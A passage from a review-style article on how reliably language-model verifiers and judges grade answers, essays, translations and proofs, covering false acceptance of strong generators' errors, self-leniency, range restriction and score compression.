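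Their explanation is that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls, one in each of the same five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to Alice's. The bags end up with the same contents if Bob picks one of the two matching balls among his six, so the probability is 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B gave this answer. GPT-4o, the verifier, correctly found that two of the six balls would work, but then calculated the probability as 1/5 and rejected the answer.

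A simple model shows why this habit mainly affects right answers. Suppose a verifier does nothing except solve the problem and compare, and its own answer is right with probability *a*. Then

true acceptance rate = *a*, and false acceptance rate = (1 − *a*) × *m*,

where *m* is the probability that the verifier's wrong answer is the same as the candidate's. On harder problems *a* falls, and the true acceptance rate falls with it. The false acceptance rate changes little if *m* is small, as it is when there are many possible wrong answers.

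Such a verifier can do worse than chance when there are few possible answers. If it always gets a three-option question wrong, it accepts no right answers and about half of the wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is 25%. With ten options, it is 44%. Zhou and colleagues found balanced accuracy below 50% on the hardest logic and reading problems, some of which have three options, but not on the ten-option knowledge questions.

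To test the explanation more widely, GPT-4.1-mini was used to check whether GPT-4o had worked out its own answer during each verification and, using the answer key, whether that work contained a mistake. The share of wrongful rejections with such a mistake rose with difficulty and reached 39.1% on hard problems. Solving mistakes are therefore a major cause, but most wrongful rejections remain unexplained. Some are also debatable. One logic problem states that platypuses are mammals and asks whether we can infer that they are reptiles. The key gives "Uncertain", because no premise rules out being both, but Qwen2.5-72B rejected that answer in favor of "No".

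### Judges that can't answer the question

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, provide stronger evidence because they controlled the answer the judge used for comparison. They collected answers from six models to 200 questions, for a total of 1,200 answers. Professionals wrote 160 of the questions, on business and finance, and the other 40 were mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a chat benchmark. Three experts graded each answer, and the researchers dropped the 14% of cases without a clear verdict.

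Five of the six models then acted as judges. They used no reference answer, their own answer as the reference, or an expert's answer. The experts had also graded the judges' own answers, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge could answer from those it couldn't.

The table gives Cohen's kappa for pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Kappa is 0 when a judge agrees with the experts no more often than expected by chance and 1 when it always agrees.

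| Judge | Could it answer the question? | No reference | Its own answer | Expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

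Without a reference answer, every judge did much worse on questions it couldn't answer itself, and Phi-4 did no better than chance on them. GPT-4o did even worse when its prompt included its own wrong answer. Giving the judges an expert's answer removed most of the difference. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, judged questions it couldn't answer about as well with an expert's answer as it judged the other questions without one.

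References help judges if they are correct, whether a person or a model wrote them. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' average agreement with the experts was 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that experts had checked, and 0.69 with expert references. When people edited the expert references to introduce a mistake, agreement fell to 0.21, and the judges rejected many right answers. With references taken from different questions, agreement was 0.50, no worse than with no reference.

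MT-Bench came with reference answers written by GPT-4. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 of them and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

Reference answers therefore work well for benchmarks, where somebody can write each answer once and use it to grade every model, but they don't help in choosing among answers to a question nobody has solved. The experiment groups answers by whether the judge could solve the question, not by which model wrote them, so it doesn't show whether a reference helps equally with strong and weak generators' errors.

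### Why strong generators' errors are harder to catch

*From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) had found earlier that judges tend to favour the better model's answer. It showed judges two answers to a mathematics problem and asked whether the first, the second, both or neither was right. The analysis focused on cases with exactly one right answer. When the better model had given it, the judges were usually accurate, and one of them, Llama 3.1 70B, sometimes came close to 100%. When the weaker model had given it, the judges' accuracy was often below 20%.

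This result is hard to interpret for two reasons. A verdict of "both right" also counted as a failure, so a 20% success rate doesn't mean that the judge chose the stronger model's wrong answer in the other 80% of cases. And questions that only the weaker model gets right are unusual, so they may be hard to judge whichever model answers them.

Zhou and colleagues' experiment avoids both problems, because verifiers see one answer at a time and every generator supplies a wrong answer to the same questions. The false acceptance rate still rose steeply with the generator's strength, for nearly every verifier and in all three subject areas. In the earlier example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers and 83% of Qwen3-32B's. The true acceptance rate changed much less, staying mostly above 70% and approaching 100% for the strongest generators.

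Mistakes in the answer keys could produce a similar pattern, but the effect is probably too small to explain the results, because each question counts equally for every generator. If a key is wrong, a strong model's right answer counts as an error, and accepting it counts as a false acceptance. Suppose a fifth of the keys were wrong, only the strong generator answered those questions correctly, and the verifier accepted 95% of truly right answers and 30% of truly wrong ones. The strong generator's false acceptance rate would then appear 13 points higher than the weak one's, compared with the 51-point difference for Qwen2.5-72B.

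Zhou and colleagues suggest that strong generators make internally consistent errors. One of their problems asks for the probability that two people who each choose one of the first six primes get an even sum. The sum is even if both choose odd primes or both choose 2, so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, then included a case with an odd sum in its total and concluded that the probability was 1. Qwen2.5-72B noticed the contradiction, calculated 13/18 and rejected the answer.

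GPT-4o missed the case where both people choose 2. It claimed that both numbers had to be odd and correctly derived 25/36 from that claim. Qwen2.5-72B could solve this problem, and did so when checking Llama's answer. But when checking GPT-4o's, it followed the argument instead of working out its own answer, repeated the false claim in its explanation, and accepted 25/36. The solve-and-compare model can't account for such cases. Under that model, Qwen2.5-72B would accept 83% of Qwen3-32B's errors only if it made the same mistake itself nearly every time.

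GPT-4.1-mini then checked 98,782 wrong answers for self-contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or mathematical facts, and missing final answers. Stronger generators' wrong answers had fewer of these surface faults. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because strong and weak generators differ in many other ways. A more direct test would be to take wrong answers from a single generator and see whether verifiers are more likely to accept those without surface faults.

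### Shared mistakes between generator and verifier

Similarity between models may also matter. Qwen3-32B comes from the same developer as the verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, while Llama-3.1-8B doesn't. Lu and colleagues compared the solutions of 12 models from four families, using a standard measure of text similarity. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions were more similar to their own. Models that were better at solving problems were more lenient towards their own errors and those of their family, but slightly stricter with other families' errors.

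Strength and similarity are hard to separate, since two strong models often give similar solutions simply because both are right. But Zhou and colleagues found the same trend with verifiers from several model families, so similarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) isolates one part of this effect, a model's leniency towards its own errors. Six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images, including their own, without being told which model had written each one. After adjustment for each verifier's general leniency and for how easily each generator's errors pass, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the verifier had produced it. A verifier that accepts half of other models' comparable errors would therefore accept between 70% and 90% of its own. Since the models weren't told which answers were their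 own, they were probably more lenient because they repeated the same mistakes when checking them.

Strong models also do some checking before they finish an answer. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from DeepSeek's models, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This is a crude measure, because a model can write "wait" without checking anything. But if the checks are real, the remaining errors are ones the model has already missed, and it is likely to miss them again in a second check.

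*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that developers should measure a verifier's false acceptance rate on errors made by the generator they plan to use it with, not on artificial errors or those of another model. Artificial errors can make a verifier look very safe. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, cites a test in which AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of artificially corrupted answers. A strict pass mark may partly explain this low rate, since the model also rejected 39.2% of the right answers. The test doesn't show how often the model would accept a strong generator's natural errors.

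### When a better verifier helps

Across all problems, models that were better at solving were also better at verifying, and the relationship was nearly linear. When Zhou and colleagues separated the problems by difficulty, they found that this pattern held mainly for medium ones. The table gives approximate figures for pairs of verifiers in mathematics.

| Average pass rate of all 15 models | Verifiers' own pass rates | Verifiers' balanced accuracy |
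|---|---|---|
| 20–30% (hard) | 60% and 40% | Both about 70% |
| 40–50% (medium) | 80% and 50% | 75% and 70% |
| 90–100% (easy) | Both nearly 100% | About 10 points apart |

On hard problems, better solvers were no better at verifying. Zhou and colleagues suggest that even the best models solved too few of these problems to judge them well. On medium problems, the correlation between solving and verifying was above 0.9, but an extra 30 points of solving ability added only about five points of balanced accuracy. On easy problems, nearly every model can find the answer, and verifiers differ in whether they detect a subtle mistake in someone else's argument, as in the example with primes.

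A developer can therefore choose a verifier for medium-difficulty problems by its solving ability, but needs to test verification directly for easy ones.

### What filtering gains

If verifiers catch more of a weak generator's errors, filtering should narrow the gap between weak and strong generators. To measure this, Zhou and colleagues calculated the verifier's precision on each problem and averaged the results. If the verifier rejected every answer to a problem, they used the generator's unfiltered accuracy.

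The clearest example with GPT-4o as the verifier comes from 181 mathematics problems with an average pass rate between 70% and 80%. Filtering reduced the gap between Gemma2-9B and the stronger Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5, a drop of 75.7%. This was an unusually good result. Over each whole subject area, filtering usually closed between 30% and 50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger generator.

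The gap between the two generators' accuracies would narrow somewhat even if the verifier were equally good at checking both. Suppose the generators are right 70% and 80% of the time, and the verifier triples each one's odds of being right. Their accuracies rise to 87.5% and 92.3%, which cuts the gap from ten points to about five. The rest of the narrowing occurs because the verifier catches the weaker generator's errors more successfully.

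Filtering answers with verifiers helped most for generators of low to medium strength. Verifiers rejected many of these models' wrong answers while still accepting most of their right ones. Filtering helped little for the strongest generators because verifiers also accepted most of their wrong answers.

A better verifier didn't solve this problem. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and found that the two verifiers gave similar gains on very easy problems, on very hard ones and with strong generators. The gains were similar because both were small, about ten points at most. When the strongest generator in the comparison answered logic and reading problems, both verifiers accepted more than half of its wrong answers, and GPT-4o accepted more of them than Qwen2.5-7B did.

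Filtering can still save money. On the same 181 problems, Qwen3-4B's answers were right 93.8% of the time, and 95.4% after GPT-4o filtered them. GPT-4o scored 95.2% when it answered the questions itself. These differences in accuracy are too small to show that one arrangement is better, but GPT-4o used far fewer tokens to check an answer (193) than to write one (482).

### Reasoning models and step-by-step checking

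Most of the verifiers in these experiments wrote fairly short explanations. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, might catch more errors, so Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode. These verifiers caught more errors on easy problems than on hard ones, which the ordinary verifiers hadn't done. But they still accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from stronger generators. The same trend appeared with Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, and with two other prompts, one of which told the verifier to solve the problem first.

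Lu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after training for reasoning. After the training, the models were better at checking answers from other model families but accepted more of their own wrong answers. A reasoning model is therefore a better choice for checking a model from another family than for checking itself.

A judge can also check each step of a solution separately. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) tests this on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 mathematics solutions by 12 models in which people have marked the first wrong step, if any. The score, out of 100, penalizes missed errors, false alarms and pointing to the wrong step.

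| Verifier | Whole solution at once | Each step separately | Each step, with repeated votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 45.0 | 60.0 | Not reported |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

The reasoning models did far better than the ordinary model of the same size. Step-by-step checking also helped, but part of its benefit came from using more computation. The solutions averaged between seven and eight steps, so checking every step took about as much computation as checking the whole solution eight times. A majority vote over eight whole-solution checks scored 77.8 with the DeepSeek model and 76.8 with QwQ-32B, only 0.8 and 2.5 points below step-by-step checking.

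The better checks also helped select better answers. With the same total computation, using reasoning evaluators to pick the best of 8 candidates scored 4.3 to 6.6 points higher than using conventional reward models to pick the best of 64.

Step-by-step checking should help catch mistakes like GPT-4o's in the primes problem, where a single false statement causes the wrong answer. But the best verifiers still scored only about 82. Because these scores combine solutions from all 12 generators, they show that verifiers have improved, but not that strong generators' errors have become as easy to catch as weak ones'.

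### Newer models and tasks without an answer key

Zhou and colleagues used only questions with an answer key and counted any response with the right final answer as correct, even if its reasoning was wrong. A verifier that rejected such a response because of its reasoning was therefore counted as making a false rejection. The results may not apply to essays, research plans or other work without a single right answer. The two acceptance rates also don't show how well a verifier ranks one right answer among many wrong ones, which matters more for best-of-N.

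Most of the models also date from 2024 and 2025, and the leading models of 2026 are far stronger as both generators and verifiers. The false acceptance rate depends on both abilities, so we can't simply extend the trend to them.

The closest test with recent models uses mathematical proofs, where the reasoning has to be valid. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 model-written proofs for university-level problems, and experts with doctoral-level training judged whether each was valid. The last column of the table shows how much a verifier's approval raises the odds that a proof is valid.

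| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Increase in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 79% | 27% | 3.0 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78% | 29% | 2.7 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 51% | 1.8 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 62% | 1.6 times |

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted more invalid proofs than any other model tested, although only GPT-5.5 was better at writing proofs for the undergraduate problems. Being good at mathematics evidently doesn't guarantee strict checking. Models also sometimes rejected invalid proofs for the wrong reason. For about a quarter of the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 rejected, its explanation didn't match the experts' account of what was wrong.

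These figures probably overstate the error rates on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which a smaller model's repeated verdicts disagreed and removed those that were easy to judge. The figures also combine proofs from different generators, so they don't show whether the strongest generators still produce the errors that are hardest to catch.

Kong and colleagues trained a stricter verifier on expert judgments. They accept a proof only if it passes all eight of the verifier's independent checks. On a separate set of proofs, the verifier did substantially better than GPT-5.5. Requiring unanimous approval reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, and it helps less when the checks miss the same errors.

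Models make the opposite mistake, rejecting valid work, when they write programs to do the checking. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra, write executable tests for the work of AI agents. Depending on the model, the tests rejected between 79% and 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. On tasks that involve changing the state of a computer system, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected every attack but accepted only 23% of valid solutions. Although a persuasive argument can't mislead a program, the program can easily reject a valid solution that its author didn't anticipate.

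## Agreement with human and reference grades at different quality levels

The quality of essays, translations and incomplete proofs is a matter of degree, so researchers test language-model judges of such work by comparing their scores with human grades. Agreement is often lower among strong candidates than across the full range of quality. Agreement also falls when candidates are closer in quality, so this difference doesn't prove that judges grade strong work less accurately.

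### Range restriction

Suppose a judge's score is the candidate's true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If quality has a standard deviation of *σ*, the correlation between score and quality is

*σ* / √(*σ*² + 1).

The table applies this to a mixed group of candidates and to a group of only strong ones, with quality and error both normally distributed.

| | Mixed group | Strong candidates only |
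|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of quality | 2 | 0.5 |
| Correlation of score with quality | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Random pairs in the right order | 85% | 65% |
| Pairs exactly 1 apart in the right order | 76% | 76% |

The last row shows that the judge is the same in both columns. The correlation falls only because the differences in quality are smaller while the errors stay the same size.

The lower correlation still matters to someone choosing among the strong candidates. The gain of best-of-N over a random choice is proportional to the correlation times the spread of quality, so it is one-eighth as large in the strong group, even though this judge is no less accurate on strong work. Conversely, adding some very bad candidates to a test raises the correlation without improving the judge.

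### Three causes of falling agreement

Agreement can fall among strong candidates because they are closer in quality, because the judge makes larger errors on them, or because their scores are all near the maximum. To separate these causes, we can take pairs with the same true gap in quality at different quality levels and count how many the judge orders correctly.

If strong candidates are only closer together in quality, the judge's accuracy for a given gap is the same at every quality level. If the judge's errors on strong candidates are twice as large, the 76% accuracy in the table drops to 64%. If the scale has no room left to separate strong candidates, accuracy for a given gap also drops, but mainly because of tied scores, and comparing the two candidates directly should recover much of the lost accuracy.

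The true gaps in quality are hard to know, because human grades contain errors and the step from 5 to 6 on a marking scale may be larger or smaller than the step from 1 to 2. Right-or-wrong questions largely avoid this problem. Zhou and colleagues compared wrong answers to the same questions, which is close to an equal-gap test, and found that verifiers accepted far more of the strong generators' errors than the weak generators'. Smaller gaps can't explain that result. The evidence is less direct for work whose quality is a matter of degree.

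### Pairs of similar quality

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed a test called SAGE to compare judges on varied and on similar answers, which they describe in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*. They collected two sets of six answers to each of 650 questions. The easy set came from six models ranging from Llama-3.2-1B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the hard set came entirely from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each judge compared all 15 pairs of answers in each set twice, with the order swapped the second time. The table shows how often the two verdicts on a pair disagreed.

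| Judge | Answers from six models | Answers from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14% | 44% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22% | 57% |
| People | 15% | 33% |

The human figures come from 20 graduate students and a sample of 50 questions. Different students judged the two orders, so the human figures include disagreement between people, while each model's figures reflect only its own inconsistency.

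Smaller quality gaps between answers could explain the whole increase in inconsistency. Suppose a judge perceives the gap between two answers with a random error, and the gaps are normally distributed. If the gaps shrink to a quarter of their former size and the error stays the same, inconsistency rises from 7% to 25%, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gaps could plausibly shrink that much when the answers come from one model instead of six very different ones. However, the answers in the hard version were probably also better on average, so SAGE's results don't rule out larger errors on strong work.

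Some of the inconsistency comes from the judge's changing standards. When a judge wrote one set of criteria per question and used it for every pair, its inconsistency fell by 16%.

SAGE measures whether a judge's preferences are consistent, which doesn't guarantee that they are correct. Among the 13 models tested, though, those with less consistent preferences also made more errors on questions with known labels, with a rank correlation of about 0.9.

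*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) measures judges' accuracy directly, using 350 pairs of one right and one wrong answer in the same style. The pairs came from GPT-4o's answers to hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding that it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Each judge compared every pair in both orders and got credit only if its verdicts favored the right answer overall and didn't contradict each other. A judge that guessed afresh each time would score 25%, or 50% if it guessed once and picked the same answer in both orders.

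GPT-4o scored 56.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.3% and o3-mini, a reasoning model, 80.9% at its highest setting. All five judges that Tan and colleagues compared did worse on 270 pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead. Claude fell to 44.8%, and Llama-3.1-70B fell from 52.3% to 45.2%. Every pair still had one right and one wrong answer, so judges seem to make more errors on a stronger generator's work. But the questions also changed. Each set contains only questions that were difficult for its generator, and those that are difficult for a stronger model are probably harder to judge.

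Newer models do well on harder material of this kind, though unevenly. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports scores of 83.9 out of 100 for GPT-5.4 and 73.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 on Hard2Verify, which tests whether a model can find the faulty steps in a chain of reasoning. Opus was usually right when it flagged a step, but it found only 62.5% of the faulty ones.

### Good translations

Machine translation allows a cleaner comparison because several evaluators have scored the same translations. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) used human grades that deduct one point for each minor error and five for each major one. It measured how well each evaluator's ranking of English-to-German translations of the same source text agreed with those grades, first for all the translations and then for only those with no major errors.

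| Evaluator | All translations | No major errors |
|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-MQM (a prompt for GPT-4) | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| xCOMET-XL | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| COMET | 0.46 | 0.20 |

The correlations fell for every evaluator, as expected from range restriction. If that were the only cause, evaluators with the same starting correlation should have had the same drop. GEMBA-MQM and COMET both started at 0.46, but COMET's correlation fell nearly three times as much. So COMET must have become worse at separating good translations, unless GEMBA-MQM became better at it. These correlations are imprecise because many good translations have identical human grades, but the difference between the two evaluators is large.

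Nine of the 15 evaluators never gave a flawless translation a top score. GEMBA-MQM recognized many flawless translations but also gave top scores to translations with errors, especially those by GPT-4, the model it uses. Agrawal and colleagues tested evaluators from 2023 and earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about today's models.

### When the scale runs out

Judges that score chat answers one at a time often give both better and worse answers scores near the top of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), answers that people preferred nearly always received high scores, often above 8 out of 10, but the rejected answers scored only slightly lower. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B gave the preferred answer a strictly higher score in 50% of pairs, and InternLM2.5-20B in 17%. Most of the remaining pairs were presumably ties.

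How much scores crowd together depends on the judge as well as the candidates. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several models scored the same solutions to research-level mathematics problems on a scale from 1 to 10. Qwen3-235B gave most of them scores near 10, while the two GPT-OSS models used much of the scale. Changing the prompt altered the GPT-OSS models' typical scores but hardly affected how they ranked the solutions.

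Judges also report ties when they compare candidates directly, without a scale. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) asked models which of two passages better answered a search query. The models called between 24% and 45% of pairs a tie, more often when comparing the best passages with acceptable ones. When they chose a passage, they were right more than 85% of the time. A finer scale wouldn't help with the tied pairs, because the judge saw both passages together and still found no difference.

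### Precision at each quality level

Item response theory, which testing agencies use to analyze exams, can show where on the quality range a judge's scores are informative. Choi and colleagues use a version called the graded response model. If a candidate has quality *θ*, the probability that it scores at least *k* is

1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*θ* − *β*ₖ))).

The threshold *β*ₖ is the quality at which a candidate has a 50% chance of scoring *k* or more. The discrimination *α* determines how sharply that chance rises with quality near the threshold.

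If a judge has five possible scores, a discrimination of 2, and thresholds at −2, −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations from average quality, a candidate at quality 2 gets full marks 88% of the time and one at quality 3 gets them 98% of the time. The score therefore barely separates the two. The standard error of a quality estimate based on a single score is about 0.9 for an average candidate, 1.5 at quality 2 and 3.8 at quality 3. The error grows because strong candidates usually get the top score already, not because the judge is more erratic with them.

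The model can therefore detect when scores have reached the end of the scale. It can't detect when a judge's errors grow with candidate quality, because it uses the same *α* for all candidates. It also estimates *θ* from the judge's own scores, so a judge that consistently rewards the wrong thing can look very precise. For this reason, Choi and colleagues compare the estimates with human ratings in a second stage.

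The first stage scores each candidate with the original prompt and with three trivial variations (typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms). It then averages the precision over all candidates into one number, the marginal reliability. Values above 0.7 count as acceptable. All seven judges had a marginal reliability between 0.84 and 0.94 for the coherence of summaries, but between 0.34 and 0.53 for whether a reply in a conversation was understandable. It is unlikely that all seven are good at the first task and unfit for the second. The understandability scale has only two values, so it has a single threshold and gives little information about replies far from it.

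### Borrowed reliability statistics

Marginal reliability also depends on how varied the candidates are, for the same reason that a correlation does. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, criticizes the 0.7 threshold on this ground and shows how misleading such figures can be. He wrote short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten facts it might contain, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check which facts were present. Because he had written the answers himself, he knew the correct verdicts.

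KR-20, a common reliability statistic, measures whether answers that satisfy one item on a checklist tend to satisfy the others. It was 0.522 for the verdicts of the judge, Haiku, and 0.523 for the correct verdicts, so a perfect judge would have scored almost the same as Haiku. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality.

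Two other statistics, the dependability index and Livingston–Lewis accuracy, are easy to mistake for the accuracy of pass-or-fail decisions. At four pass marks, Haiku's decisions were correct 90% to 96% of the time. The dependability index, a ratio based on squared distances from the pass mark, was between 0.54 and 0.68 even when calculated on the correct verdicts. Livingston–Lewis accuracy was only 0.75 to 0.85 on the correct verdicts, because it estimates whether a pass would still be a pass with different checklist items. Zhu recommends calculating any such statistic on the correct grades as well, and reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts an item and how often it wrongly rejects one.

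Haiku credited answers with 10.4% of the facts they lacked and missed only 0.1% of the facts they contained. If these rates are the same for all answers, an answer with two of the ten facts gains 0.8 points on average, and one with nine gains 0.1. A judge can therefore favor weak answers even if it treats all answers the same way, because weak answers lack more facts that it can wrongly credit.

### Essays: weak work marked up, strong work marked down

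Judges usually score essays too close to the middle of the scale. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) had 18 open-weight models mark 1,000 American school essays from 1 to 6, using the official marking guide. The models gave 97% of their scores as 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% for human markers. They gave an average of 4.00 to essays that people had scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that people had scored 1.

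Even a perfect grader would give scores somewhat closer to the middle than the human markers did. An essay with a human score of 6 is more likely to have had a generous marker than a severe one, so its true quality is probably a little lower. Human markers of these essays agree at 0.745 on quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more heavily. If that figure is treated as a correlation, a perfect grader would average about 5.2 on essays that humans scored 6 and 1.5 on those they scored 1. The models' scores were much closer to the middle than that.

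Language models also seem to grade essays by different criteria than people do. Essay length had a correlation of 0.73 with human scores and 0.42 with the typical model's scores. The typical model scored the shortest fifth of essays 0.52 points higher than people did and the longest fifth 0.78 points lower. Longer essays may not deserve their higher marks, so the human scores aren't necessarily right.

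To test how much of the disagreement came from the models' compressed scale, Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-marked essays to convert model scores to the human scale. For the average of the three best models, this raised agreement only to 0.62. Adding essay length raised it to 0.76. If the models had ranked the essays as people did and merely used too few marks, the conversion alone should have helped more, although whole-number scores limit what it can correct. The strongest commercial models agreed more closely with human markers without any conversion. On a sample of 50 essays, Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.75 and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.73, but the sample is too small to establish that they match human markers.

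Other studies found the same directions of error:

| Test | Weak work | Strong work |
|---|---|---|
| 12,100 English-language test essays in three bands | 42% of low essays placed too high | 27% of high essays placed too low |
| School essays with a human score of 5 out of 6 | – | 69% to 92% given the wrong score, often a 3 or 4 |
| Clinical drawings scored from 0 to 5 by GPT-5 | Many 0s raised to 1 | Many 5s lowered to 4 |

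The first row comes from *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026), where a Gemma model placed 85% of medium essays correctly. The model put 60% of all essays in the medium band, and a grader that put every essay there would get all the medium ones right, so the 85% doesn't show that the model was better at identifying medium essays. Even random errors also raise the scores of the weakest essays and lower those of the strongest, because an essay that belongs at either end of the scale can only be misplaced towards the middle.

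Random mistakes don't fully explain the disagreement with human scores on the drawings. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) reports that GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 drawings that humans had scored 0, but gave a 0 to only two that humans had scored 1. Random errors would normally go in both directions. Models trained on such drawings stayed close to the human scores over the whole range, so noise in the human scores is an unlikely cause.

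The second row comes from *Specialists or Generalists?* (2026). Adding example essays to the prompt raised the share of 5s marked correctly from about 10% to 31%. This suggests the models partly lacked a clear standard for a 5, though the test included few essays with that grade.

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a compressed scale harms it only if the compression creates ties, for example if essays that deserve 4, 5 and 6 all get a 4.

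### Proofs: the middle of the scale is hardest

Judges can be more accurate on strong work than on weak work, as one study of proof grading shows. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade model-written solutions to olympiad problems from 0 to 7, without a reference solution. It gave too many points to solutions that people had graded between 0 and 4, and was more accurate on those graded 5 or higher. Because it graded too high even in the middle of the scale, the errors reflect leniency towards incomplete work rather than a pull towards the center.

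Mahdavi and colleagues explain that a model can often confirm a complete proof or find that one is flawed, but has trouble deciding how much an unfinished argument is worth. That requires judging how far the argument is from a proof, which is difficult if the model can't complete it by the same route. On one of their two sets of solutions, the model grades were within one point of the human grades only 32% of the time. Giving every solution the most common grade would have been within one point 56% of the time.

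*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found a similar weak spot in another automatic grader, whose most common error was confusing incorrect solutions with partly correct ones. Its grades had a correlation of 0.87 with those of experts across 840 solutions, but these came from 14 models of varying ability, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. The grader was also occasionally too harsh on correct proofs that took an unusual approach.

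Giving a judge a reference solution and marking scheme can remove its overall leniency. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), ProofGrader, which uses both, scored 10.8% of solutions at least two points too high and 12.2% at least two points too low. It made the most errors on solutions by o3, the model it is built on.

But some models still grade too high or too low when given a reference solution and marking scheme. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, inserted errors into correct proofs to produce 48 solutions of varying quality. With both materials, Kimi K2.5 graded these solutions 2.2 points too high on average and Gemini 3 Pro 1.4 too high, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded them 0.7 too low. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, also found DeepSeek-V4-Flash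 harsh on different proofs, so a model's tendency to grade too high or too low seems fairly stable.

In Grayzel, the comparison between two judges depended on whether their grades were used for pass-or-fail decisions or for ranking. On 200 olympiad solutions, GPT-OSS-120B matched the human pass-or-fail decision 87.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 matched it 85.5% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Failing every solution would have matched 71.5% of the time. Opus ranked the solutions better, with a correlation of 0.72 with human grades, compared with 0.62 for GPT-OSS-120B. The judges could answer only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so neither could give the partial credit that human graders often award.

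### Where human graders disagree

Disagreement between human graders limits how precisely any of these studies can measure a judge. In Ospanov and colleagues' study, two experts gave proofs the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. Their weighted kappa was 0.76, compared with less than 0.70 for the models with a marking scheme and at most 0.53 without one. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), two human raters were within one level of each other on 98.2% of ratings, but one automatic judge was within one level of the human label on only 64.3%.

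Human graders can disagree mainly on one kind of answer. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three examiners grade 15 essays from a mock Thai bar exam. The examiners agreed well on ten of them, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On the five answers to the remaining question, alpha was −0.34. Some of these answers reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, and the grading rules didn't cover that case. Two examiners gave them 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

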